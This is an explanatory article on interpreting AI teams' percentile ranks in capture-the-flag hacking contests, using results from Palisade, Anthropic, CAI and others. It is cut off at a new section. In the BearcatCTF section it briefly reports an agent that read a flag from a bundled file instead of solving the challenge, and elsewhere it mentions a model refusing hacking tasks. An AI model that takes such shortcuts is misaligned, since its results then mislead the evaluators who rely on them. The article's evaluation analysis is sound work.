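# What an AI team's percentile rank in an open capture-the-flag contest shows

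## What a capture-the-flag contest is and how AI teams enter one

A capture-the-flag contest (CTF) is a hacking competition in which teams solve security challenges to find hidden strings of text called flags. Universities, security companies and groups of enthusiasts run these contests throughout the year, online and in person. One of the best known has taken place at the DEF CON security conference since 1996. Since 2025, AI developers and safety researchers have entered AI systems alongside the human teams, and they often report the results as a rank among all teams, such as "top 5%" or "top 10%".

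Most contests follow the Jeopardy format. As Janse van Rensburg and Baker explain in *CTF Events* (2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, every team in this format faces the same set of separate challenges and can attempt them in more or less any order. A challenge consists of files to download, a remote server to attack, or both, and no team can disturb another team's work. (In the main alternative, attack-defence, teams fight over a shared set of machines.)

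A flag usually has a published format, with the contest's name before some text in curly brackets. A player who finds one therefore knows they have solved the challenge, and a program can check the submission without a human judge. The text in the brackets may be random characters, which nobody can guess, or a phrase, in which case a player who has recovered half of it can sometimes guess the rest.

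Organisers sort challenges into categories, five of which appear in most contests. Cryptography challenges present an encrypted message or a flawed encryption scheme to break. In reverse engineering, the player receives a program, usually without its source code, and must work out what it does. Web challenges give the player a vulnerable website to attack, for example by entering a database command in a login form to make the site reveal the flag. In binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", the player attacks a running program through a flaw in how it handles memory. Sending the program more input than it has room for may make it crash and reveal the flag. Forensics challenges hide the flag in a corrupted file, a disk image or a recording of network traffic.

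Each correct flag earns points, and the team with the most points at the end wins. The scoreboard records which challenges each team has solved, when it solved them and its running total. In many contests, a challenge is worth fewer points as more teams solve it, and many contests break ties by speed. The scoreboard doesn't record how a team found a flag, how many people worked on it or how long they spent.

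Contests also vary widely in difficulty. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) rank them in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, with events for school pupils such as picoCTF as the easiest, university contests such as CSAW in the middle and expert contests such as DEF CON's as the hardest. Entrants' skill can vary just as widely within a single event, because many contests have an open field, meaning anyone may enter, and professionals, students and first-time players share one scoreboard.

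### One challenge, from download to flag

An easy reverse-engineering challenge from picoCTF 2022, "unpackme", was worth 200 points. A player's write-up, *picoCTF* (2022), reproduces the task, which was to reverse engineer a Python program with no further hints. The program is a few lines long and contains encrypted text, a key, an instruction that decrypts the text with the key, and a final instruction that runs the result. Running the program brings up a password prompt.

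A person solves it by reading the program. The key is in the file and the program does its own decrypting, so the player doesn't have to break any encryption, only see the decrypted text before the program runs it. In another walkthrough, *picoCTF 2022*, the player adds a single line that prints this text to the screen. The text is a second, very short program that asks for a password and prints the flag if the answer is "batteryhorse". The player doesn't need to type the password, because the printed code already contains the flag, picoCTF{175_chr157m45_85f5d0ac}. This is "its christmas" with digits for some of the letters, followed by a random-looking tail that makes it hard to guess. The player pastes the flag into the contest's website, which compares it with the stored answer and adds 200 points on the scoreboard.

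A language model cannot do any of this alone, because it only produces text. It needs software that turns some of that text into commands, runs them and feeds back the results. A model working in steps like this is an agent, and the software around it (the tools, prompts, memory and retry rules) is its harness. *InterCode* (2023), a benchmark that includes 100 picoCTF challenges, used a simple early harness. Its instructions told the model to write "cmd" before each command and "submit" before each proposed flag.

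Harnesses have grown since then, but a basic one is still small. The documentation for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing AI models, includes a complete CTF agent in about a dozen lines of code. The code sets up a two-sentence prompt, a couple of tools, a limit of three attempts, a check on the answer and a container, which is a sealed-off environment where the agent can run commands without harming anything outside.

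"Unpackme" is the example challenge in Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a newer version of the 2023 benchmark that runs on this framework. The model receives the flag format and a one-sentence instruction that the flag is in a file it can read, named unpackme.flag.py. It has two tools, one for Linux commands and one for Python. By default, the attempt ends after three wrong submissions or 50 messages.

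What follows is a loop. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, a benchmark of 40 challenges from professional-level contests, divide each turn of it into three parts:

1. Act: from what is in its memory, the model writes a response that contains a command.
2. Execute: the harness runs the command in the container and collects the output.
3. Update: the harness adds the response and the output to the memory, and the next turn begins.

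An agent can work with a short memory. The one in *Cybench* kept only the opening prompt and its last three turns. That would be enough for "unpackme", because an agent that took the human player's route would display the file on the first turn, run a copy with the extra print line on the second and submit the flag on the third. As with a person, the submitted string must match the flag.

In a live contest, somebody also has to fetch the challenges from the organisers' website and submit the flags. The AI company Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven security competitions in 2025, and Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes two ways of doing this. At picoCTF, a researcher at first copied the challenges into a chat window by hand, and Claude's score rose slowly. It rose much faster once Claude could work directly in Kali Linux, an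 operating system that comes with hacking tools installed. At another contest, Claude had tools to read the challenge files and submit flags by itself, so the researcher started it and then continued moving into a new apartment.

By the spring of 2026, a single contestant could build a similar setup with a commercial subscription. In Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a player at the BSidesSF contest describes writing a script, with AI help, that downloaded each challenge into its own folder. The player then opened a separate session of the coding agent Claude Code in each folder with the prompt "solve this CTF challenge keeping track of progress", moved between the windows, and occasionally steered an agent in a better direction. Coding agents could solve every challenge at that event, which was on the easy to medium side, except for a few puzzles about finding information in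 public sources.

### Elicitation, and why evaluators want a human comparison

The same model can do badly in one harness and well in another. Evaluators use the word elicitation for the work of getting a model to show the most it can do on a task. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) solved 95% of the *InterCode* challenges they attempted, where earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%. Those three figures come from different models and slightly different sets of challenges, so they overstate the effect of elicitation alone. The same study includes a cleaner comparison, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 challenges with a basic harness and one attempt at each, and 79 with better tools, a prompt that made it reason before each command, a planning step, more turns and five attempts. Elicitation can also fail because a model refuses to try, which looks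 like a lack of skill in a table of results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at hacking challenges and found that one model had refused to engage with the task in about 30% of its attempts.

Better elicitation raises an agent's score, but readers still need something to compare the score with. A score of 95% on school-level puzzles may be less impressive than 20% on puzzles for experts, and most readers cannot tell which kind they are looking at. Benchmark designers try to solve this by adding human data. Zhang and colleagues list how long the first human team needed for each challenge in the original contest, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Entering an agent in the contest itself compares it with human teams directly. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber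 capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, argue that a head-to-head result is easier to interpret than a benchmark score and more useful for policy. An official who has never seen a hacking challenge can still understand that an agent finished ahead of nine in ten human teams.

Contests have two further attractions. Their challenges are new, whereas the answers to an old benchmark may have found their way into a model's training data. Turtayev and colleagues saw hints of this when an agent that was stuck sometimes submitted the flag of an unrelated challenge, and the test they ran to settle the matter was inconclusive. A contest also starts and ends on fixed dates. Anthropic points out that even several days leave too little time to improve the model, so the result is an honest snapshot of what it could do that week. (The harness is another matter, since a team can spend months on it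 beforehand.)

Include Security, which tests clients' systems for a living, notes that CTF challenges suit AI because the goal is unambiguous, the programs are small, feedback is immediate, and players have published many solutions to similar puzzles. A professional test of a real system may involve millions of lines of code and no flag to confirm that a suspected weakness is real. So even at its best, a contest compares AI teams with people at playing CTFs, not at security work in general.

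### Two headlines from March 2025

The usual way to state that comparison is "top x%", where

x = 100 × final rank ÷ number of teams counted.

A team that finishes 10th out of 200 counted teams is in the top 5%. A smaller percentage is better, unlike percentiles on school tests, where the 95th is better than the 90th.

Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, worked with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, to organise AI tracks at two contests in March 2025. They reported that AI teams ranked in the top 5% at the first, AI vs. Humans, and in the top 10% at the second, Cyber Apocalypse, which began a week later. Someone who knew only these percentages would conclude that the AI teams did very well at both contests, but slightly worse at the second.

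The best-placed AI entry at both events was an agent called CAI. It solved 19 of the 20 challenges at AI vs. Humans and 20 of 62 at Cyber Apocalypse, yet the headlines about the two results sound almost alike. To interpret either headline, a reader needs to know which teams the percentage counts, how strong those teams were, how the rules turned solved challenges into ranks, how long the event ran, how hard the challenges were, what had entered as an "AI team", and whether the human teams were using AI too.

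## Which teams are counted in the percentile

Palisade Research calculated "top 5%" and "top 10%" by dividing the best AI team's rank by the number of registered teams. At each contest, more than half of those teams never solved a challenge. Both percentages more than double if you count only active teams, meaning those that solved at least one challenge. Petrov and Volkov give both versions in the body of their paper, but only the more flattering pair in the abstract.

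### The two contests

AI vs. Humans ran online for 48 hours from 14 March 2025 and had 20 challenges. According to CTFtime, a website that lists contests, the challenges covered only cryptography and reverse engineering and ranged in difficulty from Very Easy to Medium. Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that developed CAI, won $750 of the $7,500 prize pool for the best AI result.

To make it easy for AI teams to take part, Palisade used challenges that players could solve on their own computers, without attacking a remote server. It had also tested one of its own agents, React&Plan, on older tasks in the same style, and aimed for a difficulty at which AI would solve about half. The AI teams did much better than that. The last two columns show each rank divided by the 403 registered teams and by the 158 active ones.

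| Agent | Solved (of 20) | Rank | Top x% of registered | Top x% of active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | 5.0 | 12.7 |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5.2 | 13.3 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 | 7.4 | 19.0 |
| imperturbable | 19 | 33 | 8.2 | 20.9 |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | 8.4 | 21.5 |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | 16.1 | 41.1 |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 | 66 | 16.4 | 41.8 |

React&Plan, the agent Palisade had used to set the difficulty, solved 70% of the challenges and still came last in this table.

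Cyber Apocalypse, which began on 21 March and ran for five days, was a much bigger and broader contest. Hack The Box's official event page, *Cyber Apocalypse 2025*, advertised free entry, teams of up to 20 players, challenges from beginner to advanced level and prizes worth more than $95,000. There were 62 challenges in 11 categories. Some contained more than one flag, so CAI's result is reported in two ways. Petrov and Volkov report 20 of 62 challenges, while *CAI*, the developers' own account of the agent (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), reports 30 of 77 flags.

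Palisade also invited the AI teams from the first contest to this one, but only two AI teams took part, with four agents between them. This contest had 8,129 registered teams, of which 3,994 were active.

| Agent | Solved (of 62) | Rank | Top x% of registered | Top x% of active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 20 | 859 | 10.6 | 21.5 |
| Palisade Claude Code | 5 | 2,496 | 30.7 | 62.5 |
| Palisade Aider | 3 | 2,953 | 36.3 | 73.9 |
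| Palisade React&Plan | 2 | 3,199 | 39.4 | 80.1 |

These results were lower because Palisade had not built its harness to interact with remote machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required, and because CAI's developers stopped their agent after three hours, when it was in 22nd place.

CAI missed the top 10% of the 8,129 teams by 47 places, since the cutoff was 812th place. The choice between the last two columns matters much more. React&Plan solved two of the 62 challenges and ranked in the top 40% of registered teams. Of the 4,930 teams that finished below it, 4,135 had solved nothing.

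### Converting one percentage into the other

A reader who knows what share of the registered teams were active can convert between the two columns. Suppose that N teams register and a fraction *a* of them solve something, so that there are *a*N active teams. For a team with rank r, x is 100r/N among registered teams. Its rank among active teams is still r, because every team that solved nothing sits below every team that solved something. So its percentage among active teams is

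100r ÷ *a*N = x ÷ *a*.

If a fraction *a* of registered teams were active, the top x% of registered teams is the top x/*a*% of active teams. At AI vs. Humans, 158 of 403 registered teams were active (*a* = 0.392), so the top 4.96% of registered teams was the top 12.7% of active teams. At Cyber Apocalypse, 3,994 of 8,129 were active (*a* = 0.491), so the top 10.57% of registered teams was the top 21.5% of active teams.

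The lowest-ranked active team is therefore always in the top 100*a*% of registered teams. At AI vs. Humans, solving one Very Easy challenge guaranteed a team a place in the top 40%. At Cyber Apocalypse, one solve was enough for the top half. The median registered team scored zero at both contests, so a team needed only one solve to beat it.

The active share varies a lot between contests. Anthropic gives both counts needed to calculate it for picoCTF 2025. CSIT's *TISC 2025 Summary* does the same for a 16-day contest for individuals, run by a Singaporean government agency. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* has figures for NeuroGrid, a November 2025 contest that counted human-only and AI teams separately.

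| Contest | Registered | Solved at least one | Active share | Top 5% of registered equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TISC 2025 | 1,325 | 920 | 69% | top 7.2% of active |
| picoCTF 2025 | 10,460 | 6,533 | 62% | top 8.0% |
| Cyber Apocalypse 2025 | 8,129 | 3,994 | 49% | top 10.2% |
| AI vs. Humans | 403 | 158 | 39% | top 12.8% |
| NeuroGrid, human-only teams | 1,337 | 441 | 33% | top 15.2% |

A team in the top 5% of registered teams might be in the top 7% or the top 15% of teams that solved at least one challenge, and readers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

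### One finish, two percentages

Anthropic's Claude also competed in AI vs. Humans, and Anthropic reports that it came 30th out of 161 teams, which is the top 18.6%. Petrov and Volkov's table lists FCT at rank 30. They describe FCT as coming from a frontier lab, so it is almost certainly Claude. Out of their 403 registered teams, the same finish is in the top 7.4%.

Both figures are correct. Anthropic's 161 is close to Palisade's count of 158 active teams, so Anthropic evidently left out teams that never scored. For picoCTF, however, Anthropic counted all 10,460 teams in the same post, which put Claude 297th, in the top 3%. Among teams that solved something, Claude was in the top 4.5%.

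Counting active teams at one contest and registered teams at another can change which result looks better. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), a later paper about CAI, calculates the share of teams CAI beat at each of five contests. It counts 163 teams at AI vs. Humans, which is close to the number of active teams, and 8,129 at Cyber Apocalypse, which is every team that registered. On those numbers CAI finished in the top 12.9% at AI vs. Humans and the top 10.6% at Cyber Apocalypse, so the Cyber Apocalypse result looks slightly better. When the same kind of count is used for both contests, the AI vs. Humans result is clearly better: 5.0% against 10.6% of registered teams, or 12.7% against 21.5% of active teams.

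### Where the sources disagree

The published accounts of AI vs. Humans differ on several basic numbers. Most of the differences have a likely explanation.

Sources give the number of AI entries as six, seven or eight. Petrov and Volkov count six AI teams among the active ones but list seven agents in their results, probably because they counted Palisade as one team although it ran two agents with separate places on the scoreboard. Anthropic and Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) both count eight. Petrov and Volkov's appendix on how they recruited the AI teams supports that number, since it lists six entrants from outside Palisade (a startup, a research group, a frontier lab and three individuals), which make eight with Palisade's two agents. Only two of the individuals' entries appear by name.

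The same missing entry would explain the disagreement over how many AI teams solved 19 challenges. Petrov and Volkov say four. Hack The Box says five, and Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) repeats that figure. Anthropic says that Claude came fourth among the AI teams, but FCT is third in Palisade's table. If one more AI entry finished between 22nd and 29th, FCT would move down to fourth. That entry would also have solved 19 challenges, because the teams at ranks 21 and 30 both did. This explanation is also consistent with Hack The Box's statement that a sixth AI team solved 18.

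The number of active teams is less certain. Petrov and Volkov count 152 active human teams, and adding eight AI entries gives 160, while Anthropic gives 161 and the later CAI paper gives 163. Nobody explains the remaining gap, but it barely changes the percentile, since rank 20 is in the top 12.7% of 158 teams and the top 12.3% of 163.

CAI's own rank is also slightly uncertain. Palisade reports it as 20th, the later CAI paper reports it as 21st, and one Hack The Box article describes it as both 20th and "just outside the top 20". Twentieth fits best with Hack The Box's statement that 19 human teams solved every challenge, since those teams would fill the first 19 places.

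Hack The Box wrote that AI teams competed against "403 human teams", but that total includes the AI entries and all the teams that never scored. It also reported that about 12% of active human teams (19 of roughly 150) solved all 20 challenges. Axios dropped the word "active" and reported 12% of human teams, although the share of all registered human teams was about 5%.

### The case for each count

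The registered total has some advantages. It doesn't depend on how hard the challenges are, and human teams use it to report their results. In *Cyber Apocalypse 2025 CTF* (2025), a team of four from the Indian institute IIIT Kottayam reports coming 487th out of 8,130 teams, one more team than Palisade counted. If an AI developer and a student team both divide by the registered total, their percentages are at least comparable with each other.

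Registering takes almost no effort. At Cyber Apocalypse, people only had to create a free account, name a team (one member was enough), and join the event. Some people sign up and then forget, or find that their friends are busy that weekend. An AI team that ranks above them has not beaten them in any useful sense. AI entries can go unused too. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that only 46 of the 93 agent accounts at a 2026 Hack The Box contest were active.

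Counting active teams removes these absentees, but it also removes teams that tried and failed. For NeuroGrid, Hack The Box published the number of teams that attempted a challenge as well as the number that solved one. Of the 1,337 human-only teams that registered, 379 attempted no challenges, 517 attempted at least one but solved none, and 441 solved at least one. The 517 teams that tried and failed were real opponents, and an AI team that solved a challenge did beat them. A human-only team that finished 50th among its peers would have been in the top 3.7% of registered teams, the top 5.2% of those that attempted a challenge and the top 11.3% of those that solved one.

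In that example, counting every team that attempted a challenge gives a percentile much closer to the one based on all registered teams. Counting attempts may well have made less difference at AI vs. Humans, where the challenges were easier and fewer teams are likely to have tried some and solved none.

The active count also includes casual entrants. At Cyber Apocalypse, anyone who submitted at least one challenge received a 15% discount on a Hack The Box subscription, and players with one solve could enter a daily draw for a Flipper Zero, a pocket-sized hacking gadget. Both offers gave people a reason to solve one easy challenge and then stop.

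The fairest denominator is probably the number of teams that attempted something, though it would include teams that looked at one challenge and gave up. Petrov and Volkov do not report this number for either contest. Hack The Box may well be able to work it out, since it estimates a challenge's difficulty from the time between a player first downloading its files, or starting its server, and submitting the flag. The two published counts still give a range for each contest. Among teams that made an attempt, CAI finished somewhere between the top 5.0% and the top 12.7% at AI vs. Humans, and between the top 10.6% and the top 21.5% at Cyber Apocalypse.

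### Why a rank among teams is not a rank among people

Petrov and Volkov conclude that the best AI at Cyber Apocalypse "outperforms 90% humans". CAI finished ahead of 89.4% of registered teams and 78.5% of active ones, so 90% is a little generous even for teams. The bigger problem is that the scoreboard ranks teams of different sizes, not individual people.

The 8,129 teams at Cyber Apocalypse had 18,369 players, an average of 2.3 each, and teams could have from one to 20 players. If the stronger teams were also larger, the 858 teams ahead of CAI had a larger share of the players than of the teams. Hack The Box says that many of the top teams at AI vs. Humans had five members. As an illustration, if the teams ahead of CAI at Cyber Apocalypse also averaged five, they had 4,290 players, or 23% of the total. CAI then finished ahead of about 90% of the teams, but those teams had only 77% of the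 players. Neither Palisade nor Hack The Box has published team sizes by rank.

Even a full list of team sizes wouldn't show how CAI compares with individuals, because a team's score combines its members' work. Someone on a team that beat CAI may have found one flag or none, and would have finished far below CAI if they had competed alone. A very good player who entered alone and stopped after an hour may have finished behind CAI despite being at least as skilled. Team size doesn't reliably predict rank either, as a team of two came second at AI vs. Humans.

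A claim about teams is easier to defend. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, refers only to teams. For AI vs. Humans, that claim holds whether we count all registered teams or only active ones, since even the lowest-ranked agent in Palisade's table finished in the top 42% of active teams. At Cyber Apocalypse, all four agents finished in the top 40% of registered teams, but only CAI finished in the top half of active teams.

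## How the strength of the human field changes the result

A percentile rank gives a beginner with one easy solve the same weight as a team of professionals, even when only active teams are counted. The same agent can therefore finish in the top tenth of one contest and near the bottom of another with the same number of active teams, if the second field is much stronger.

### Who enters an open contest

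Strong teams often enter contests meant for less experienced players. ångstromCTF is mainly for high-school students, but kalmarunionen and justCatTheFish took the top two places among the 1,299 teams on CTFtime's 2023 scoreboard. A year later, the same two teams came 2nd and 9th at PlaidCTF, one of the hardest contests of the year, where CTFtime lists 486 scoring teams. Other organisers invite a mix of skill levels. CSAW's qualifying round is entry-level, according to its organisers' description on CTFtime, but is also for advanced students and for professionals who want to practise.

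The lower part of the scoreboard includes people who are learning, or who play for an hour and leave. CTFtime has the full 2026 scoreboard for BearcatCTF, a 24-hour contest that the Cincinnati group Cyber@UC runs for all skill levels. The winner had 4,415 points, and exactly half of the 362 scoring teams had less than a tenth of that. Thirty-five teams had 50 points, the lowest score and probably a single easy challenge. Team names such as JustTryingItOut, SoloStudy and 5o10_Lon31y_Pers0n give some idea of who was playing. The 81st-place team's name includes "l4t3 st4rt in 02:00 WIB" (western Indonesian time), which was two hours after the contest began.

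Strong teams don't always make a full effort. According to CTFtime, the team dcua came 4th of 1,074 at BYUCTF in May 2025 but 55th of 362 at BearcatCTF nine months later, perhaps because only a couple of its members were free that weekend. CTFtime counts only a team's ten best results in its yearly rating, so a half-hearted entry doesn't lower a good team's rating. An AI team that finishes ahead of a well-known team may therefore not have beaten that team at full strength.

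Team size varies just as much. BYUCTF sets no limit. At the top end, the winning team's photograph in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Hacking Team Wins Fourth Straight, Record Ninth Overall DEF CON* shows about 60 people. The university's players had joined with a Canadian university team and hackers from a security company. In *Organizers Proposal, 2025 DEF CON CTF* (2025), its bid to run that contest, the Overseers Collective calls such mergers a troubling trend.

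### One agent in a mixed field

Suppose 1,000 human teams enter a contest with 30 challenges. Of these, 500 solve nothing, 350 solve 1 to 8 challenges, 120 solve 9 to 20, and 30 solve 21 to 30. An agent also enters and solves 15. Of the 120 teams in the 9-to-20 group, 60 solve more than the agent and 60 solve fewer. With the 30 teams in the top group, that puts 90 teams ahead of the agent, so it finishes 91st.

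| Human teams in the comparison | Agent's place | Top x% |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 91st | 9.1 |
| The 500 active teams | 91st | 18.2 |
| The best 150 | 91st | about 60 |
| The best 30 | last | – |

All four rows describe the same performance. The top row would probably appear in a press release, but the bottom two would matter more to someone asking whether the agent could replace an expert.

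The arithmetic behind the top row separates the agent from its opponents. For each group of teams, let p be the group's share of the field and q the share of the group that beats the agent. Then, ignoring the agent's own place,

x = 100 × (the sum of p × q over all groups).

Here, half of the 9-to-20 group and all of the top group beat the agent, so x = 100 × (0.12 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 1) = 9. The values of q measure how well the agent does against each kind of team on these challenges. The values of p depend only on which teams enter, so organisers can change them without changing the agent. If they advertise in schools and 1,000 more beginner teams enter, none of which solves more than eight challenges, the agent is still 91st but moves into the top 4.6%. In a field of 100 teams, with 20 from the 1-to-8 group, 50 from the 9-to-20 group and 30 from the top group, the same 15 solves would put it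 56th, in the bottom half.

The AI advantage was also smaller among the top teams at NeuroGrid. AI-augmented teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate across the whole field but only 1.69 times the human rate among the top 5%, according to Help Net Security.

### Anthropic's seven contests

Claude's 2025 results are a useful test because one developer entered its models in very different fields within five months and published the failures too. Two of the seven events were rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), in which students protect a network from attackers supplied by the organisers, so teams have no solve counts. Anthropic gives no field size for the DEF CON qualifier, so the figure in the table comes from TU Wien Informatics' *KuKHofhackerei qualifies for DEF CON 2025 in Las Vegas!* (2025), about an Austrian team that came sixth and reached the finals.

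| Contest (2025) | Field | Teams | Claude solved | Rank | Top x% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDC Western qualifier, February | College teams | 28 | – | 10th | 35.7 |
| picoCTF, March | Open, mainly for high-school students | 10,460 registered | 32 of 41 | 297th | 2.8 |
| AI vs. Humans, March | Open, with eight AI teams | 161 | 19 of 20 | 30th | 18.6 |
| CCDC Western regional, March | College teams that had qualified | 9 | – | 6th | 66.7 |
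| PlaidCTF, April | Open, expert level | not given | 0 | – | – |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | Open, expert level | over 1,300 | 0 | – | – |
| Airbnb, June | Invited teams from technology companies, up to five people each | about 180 | 15 of 30 | 39th | about 22 |

Anthropic says Claude often placed in the top 25%. It did so in three of the seven contests: picoCTF, AI vs. Humans and Airbnb (where it was 4th after an hour).

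Claude solved 95% of the challenges at AI vs. Humans and 78% at picoCTF, but its percentile was much worse at AI vs. Humans. The gap in percentile stays wide even if you count only active teams at both contests. picoCTF is for school pupils and attracts thousands of teams that solve a few easy challenges and stop, while 19 human teams at AI vs. Humans solved every challenge.

The two CCDC rounds come closest to changing the field while keeping the task the same. At the qualifier, Anthropic's researchers had accidentally given Claude an outdated version of a tool for running commands. It had better tools at the regional, but its percentile still worsened from 36 to 67, probably because the weaker college teams had gone. The comparison is rough because one place among the regional's nine teams is worth 11 percentage points, and the regional lasted twice as long. Claude also had advantages over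 the students. The attackers targeted it less aggressively at the qualifier, and at the regional it didn't have to defend physical equipment such as security cameras.

Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, and it would have scored zero against any opponents. The strength of the field affected only how many teams tied with it. Anthropic reports that about 70% of PlaidCTF's entrants also solved nothing.

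A percentile means very little in a tie that large. Suppose that 486 teams scored, as in 2024, and that they were 30% of the field. Then about 1,620 teams entered, and 1,134 of them tied on zero. If tied teams all take the best place available, each is 487th and in the top 30%. If they take the worst place, each is last. If they take the average, each is in the top 65%. A developer could truthfully claim any of these, and so could a team that registered but never attempted a challenge. Anthropic sensibly gave no rank. It is more useful to know that Claude made numerous attempts and could not solve even the easiest challenge.

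### Two AI teams in 2026

By 2026, AI teams were competing against much stronger fields. Codegate, an international contest in Seoul, invited an "AI hacker" to its July finals. KAIST, a South Korean university, had developed it with the Codegate Security Forum, and it worked without human intervention. The general division had 21 teams: the AI, the previous year's winner and the 19 best teams from the online qualifier, according to 김 (2026) in the ZDNet Korea article *"KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경"*. In a later article, *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*, 김 (2026) reported that the AI finished 18th, which put it in the top 86%, ahead of three teams.

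The AI also came second in the junior division, where 20 finalists under 19 competed as individuals. Adding the AI makes 21 entrants, so it finished in the top 10%. The same system finished near the bottom of the general division at the same event. Stronger opponents are not the only reason for the difference, since the general final lasted 24 hours and the junior final 12. The divisions may also have different challenges, with some in common, according to the qualifier rules on CTFtime.

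Placing 18th of 21 in the finals is a better result than it looks, because 3,333 people from 88 countries entered the qualifier and nearly all of them were eliminated. But it doesn't show that the AI was in the top few per cent of that whole field. The AI entered the finals as a guest, and its place there doesn't show that it would have qualified. A team can beat three finalists on the day and still lose to many of the teams that narrowly missed the finals.

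The AI's rank also changed a lot during the contest, from 18th after one hour to 7th after four, then briefly higher, and back to 18th at the end. Someone who read only the afternoon's headline would have put the AI in the top third. An official from the company running the event told 김 that early standings meant little, because challenge values were still changing and many teams had solved challenges but not yet submitted the flags.

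The human finalists also had help from AI. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports the view that AI still could not match human strategy on complex problems, but also that combining several AI models decided who won. According to sylvie.fyi's *ritsec 2026*, many players already believed that a team could not place well in a hard contest without AI.

Five months earlier, an AI team called Orange had come 20th out of 362 teams at BearcatCTF. That was two places lower than the AI at Codegate, but the larger field put Orange in the top 5.5%. Orange and Wu's *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* describes a system in which one Claude model planned, a second solved the challenges, and a third kept notes on techniques that had worked. The system solved 40 of 44 challenges. It checked any solve that took less than three minutes, and one check showed that the agent had read the flag from a file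 that came with the challenge instead of breaking into the service. The agent then had to solve that challenge properly.

Every team on this scoreboard had scored, so the 5.5% already uses the stricter of the two usual counts. The scoreboard is also complete, so the exercise from the mixed-field example can be repeated with real teams.

| Teams counted at BearcatCTF | Number | Orange's top x% |
|---|---|---|
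| All that scored | 362 | 5.5 |
| More than 100 points | 283 | 7.1 |
| At least a tenth of the winner's points | 181 | 11.0 |
| At least a quarter | 107 | 18.7 |
| At least half | 39 | 51.3 |

Orange placed 20th, the median, among the 39 teams that earned at least half of the winner's points.

Both this kind of table and the mixed-field example sort teams by how they finished in the contest itself, so the choice of cutoff determines the result. Any team that finishes 20th, as Orange did, is last among the top 20. Some of the teams below the cutoff may also have been good teams that stopped early. A fairer comparison would group teams by something known before the contest, such as their past results.

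The team's accounts of its own entry also disagree. Orange and Wu describe 24 hours of unattended operation, although people fed the challenges to the system in rough order of priority. *BearcatCTF 2026 Case Study* (2026), from Claw-Stack, the software project behind the entry, says no human solved anything, but gives the length as 48 hours, which doesn't match the contest's published times. One of these accounts lists a hard binary-exploitation challenge among the four failures, while the other says the system solved all five challenges in that category and failed only on images. A third page, Claw-Stack's *Top 6%. 40 of 44 Challenges Solved*, also credits "deep team expertise". CTFtime confirms the rank, but the conflicting accounts make it harder to know how much of the result to credit to the AI.

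### CTFtime's weights as a guide to field strength

Most readers will never study a scoreboard this closely. A quicker guide is the weight that CTFtime gives each contest for its yearly team ranking. On published scoreboards, a team's rating points follow the formula

rating points = weight × (team's points ÷ winner's points + 1 ÷ place).

The winner of a contest earns rating points equal to twice the contest's weight. BearcatCTF's winner earned 47.78 points, so that contest's weight was 23.89. PlaidCTF's 2024 winner earned 190.38, so its weight was 95.19. Orange earned 17.88 rating points for coming 20th at BearcatCTF. A team at PlaidCTF could have earned the same number with less than a fifth of the winner's score.

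A contest's CTFtime weight is some evidence of the strength of its field, because strong teams that care about the ranking have a reason to enter heavily weighted contests. But it is only an indirect measure. According to CTFtime's explanation of the rating, the weight depends on the challenges, the organisation, and the participating teams or a public vote, and the calculation uses weights from previous years. A contest can therefore keep a high weight in a year when few good teams enter.

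The votes reflect both how hard a contest was and how much players enjoyed it. Voting opens when a contest starts and closes a week after it ends. In a vote that closed in August 2025, several players on CTFtime gave 82, close to the maximum, for hard and well-made challenges. Two others gave 30 and 35 because one challenge had turned out to be unsolvable. Their complaint was fair, but the unsolvable challenge didn't make the field weaker. In a 2026 vote on CTFtime, the visible voters all gave the maximum of 25, with comments such as "mega cool ctf!".

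Some of the resulting weights are implausible as measures of strength. CTFtime gives the 2025 DEF CON qualifier, where teams compete for places at one of the world's top contests, a weight of 69.44. It gives DawgCTF, which took place the following weekend and which its organisers call introductory, 69.00. The student-run GPN CTF went from 46.00 in 2025 to 69.00 a year later, although its organisers described the challenges in the same words both times. The high-school contest ångstromCTF had a weight of 86.3 in 2023, more than the DEF CON qualifier had two years later. CSAW's qualifier, which attracts professionals, had only 16.47 in 2025.

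So a gap as wide as the one between PlaidCTF and BearcatCTF probably reflects a real difference in the opposition, while a gap of ten or twenty points may not. An alternative is to rate teams by whom they beat, as the player niklasb did for the 2016 season in *ctf glicko2*. It used Glicko-2, which adjusts each competitor's rating according to the strength of its opponents. Because teams bring very different numbers of players to different events, niklasb counted only the top teams at each contest, on the assumption that they had all been trying. An AI team that entered enough contests and finished high enough could be rated this way, and that rating wouldn't improve just because a thousand beginners had signed up.

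## How points, score decay and tie-breaks turn solves into ranks

A team's rank depends on both what it solved and the scoring rule. A team with many easy flags can finish above a team with a few hard ones under one rule and below it under another.

### Fixed points and score decay

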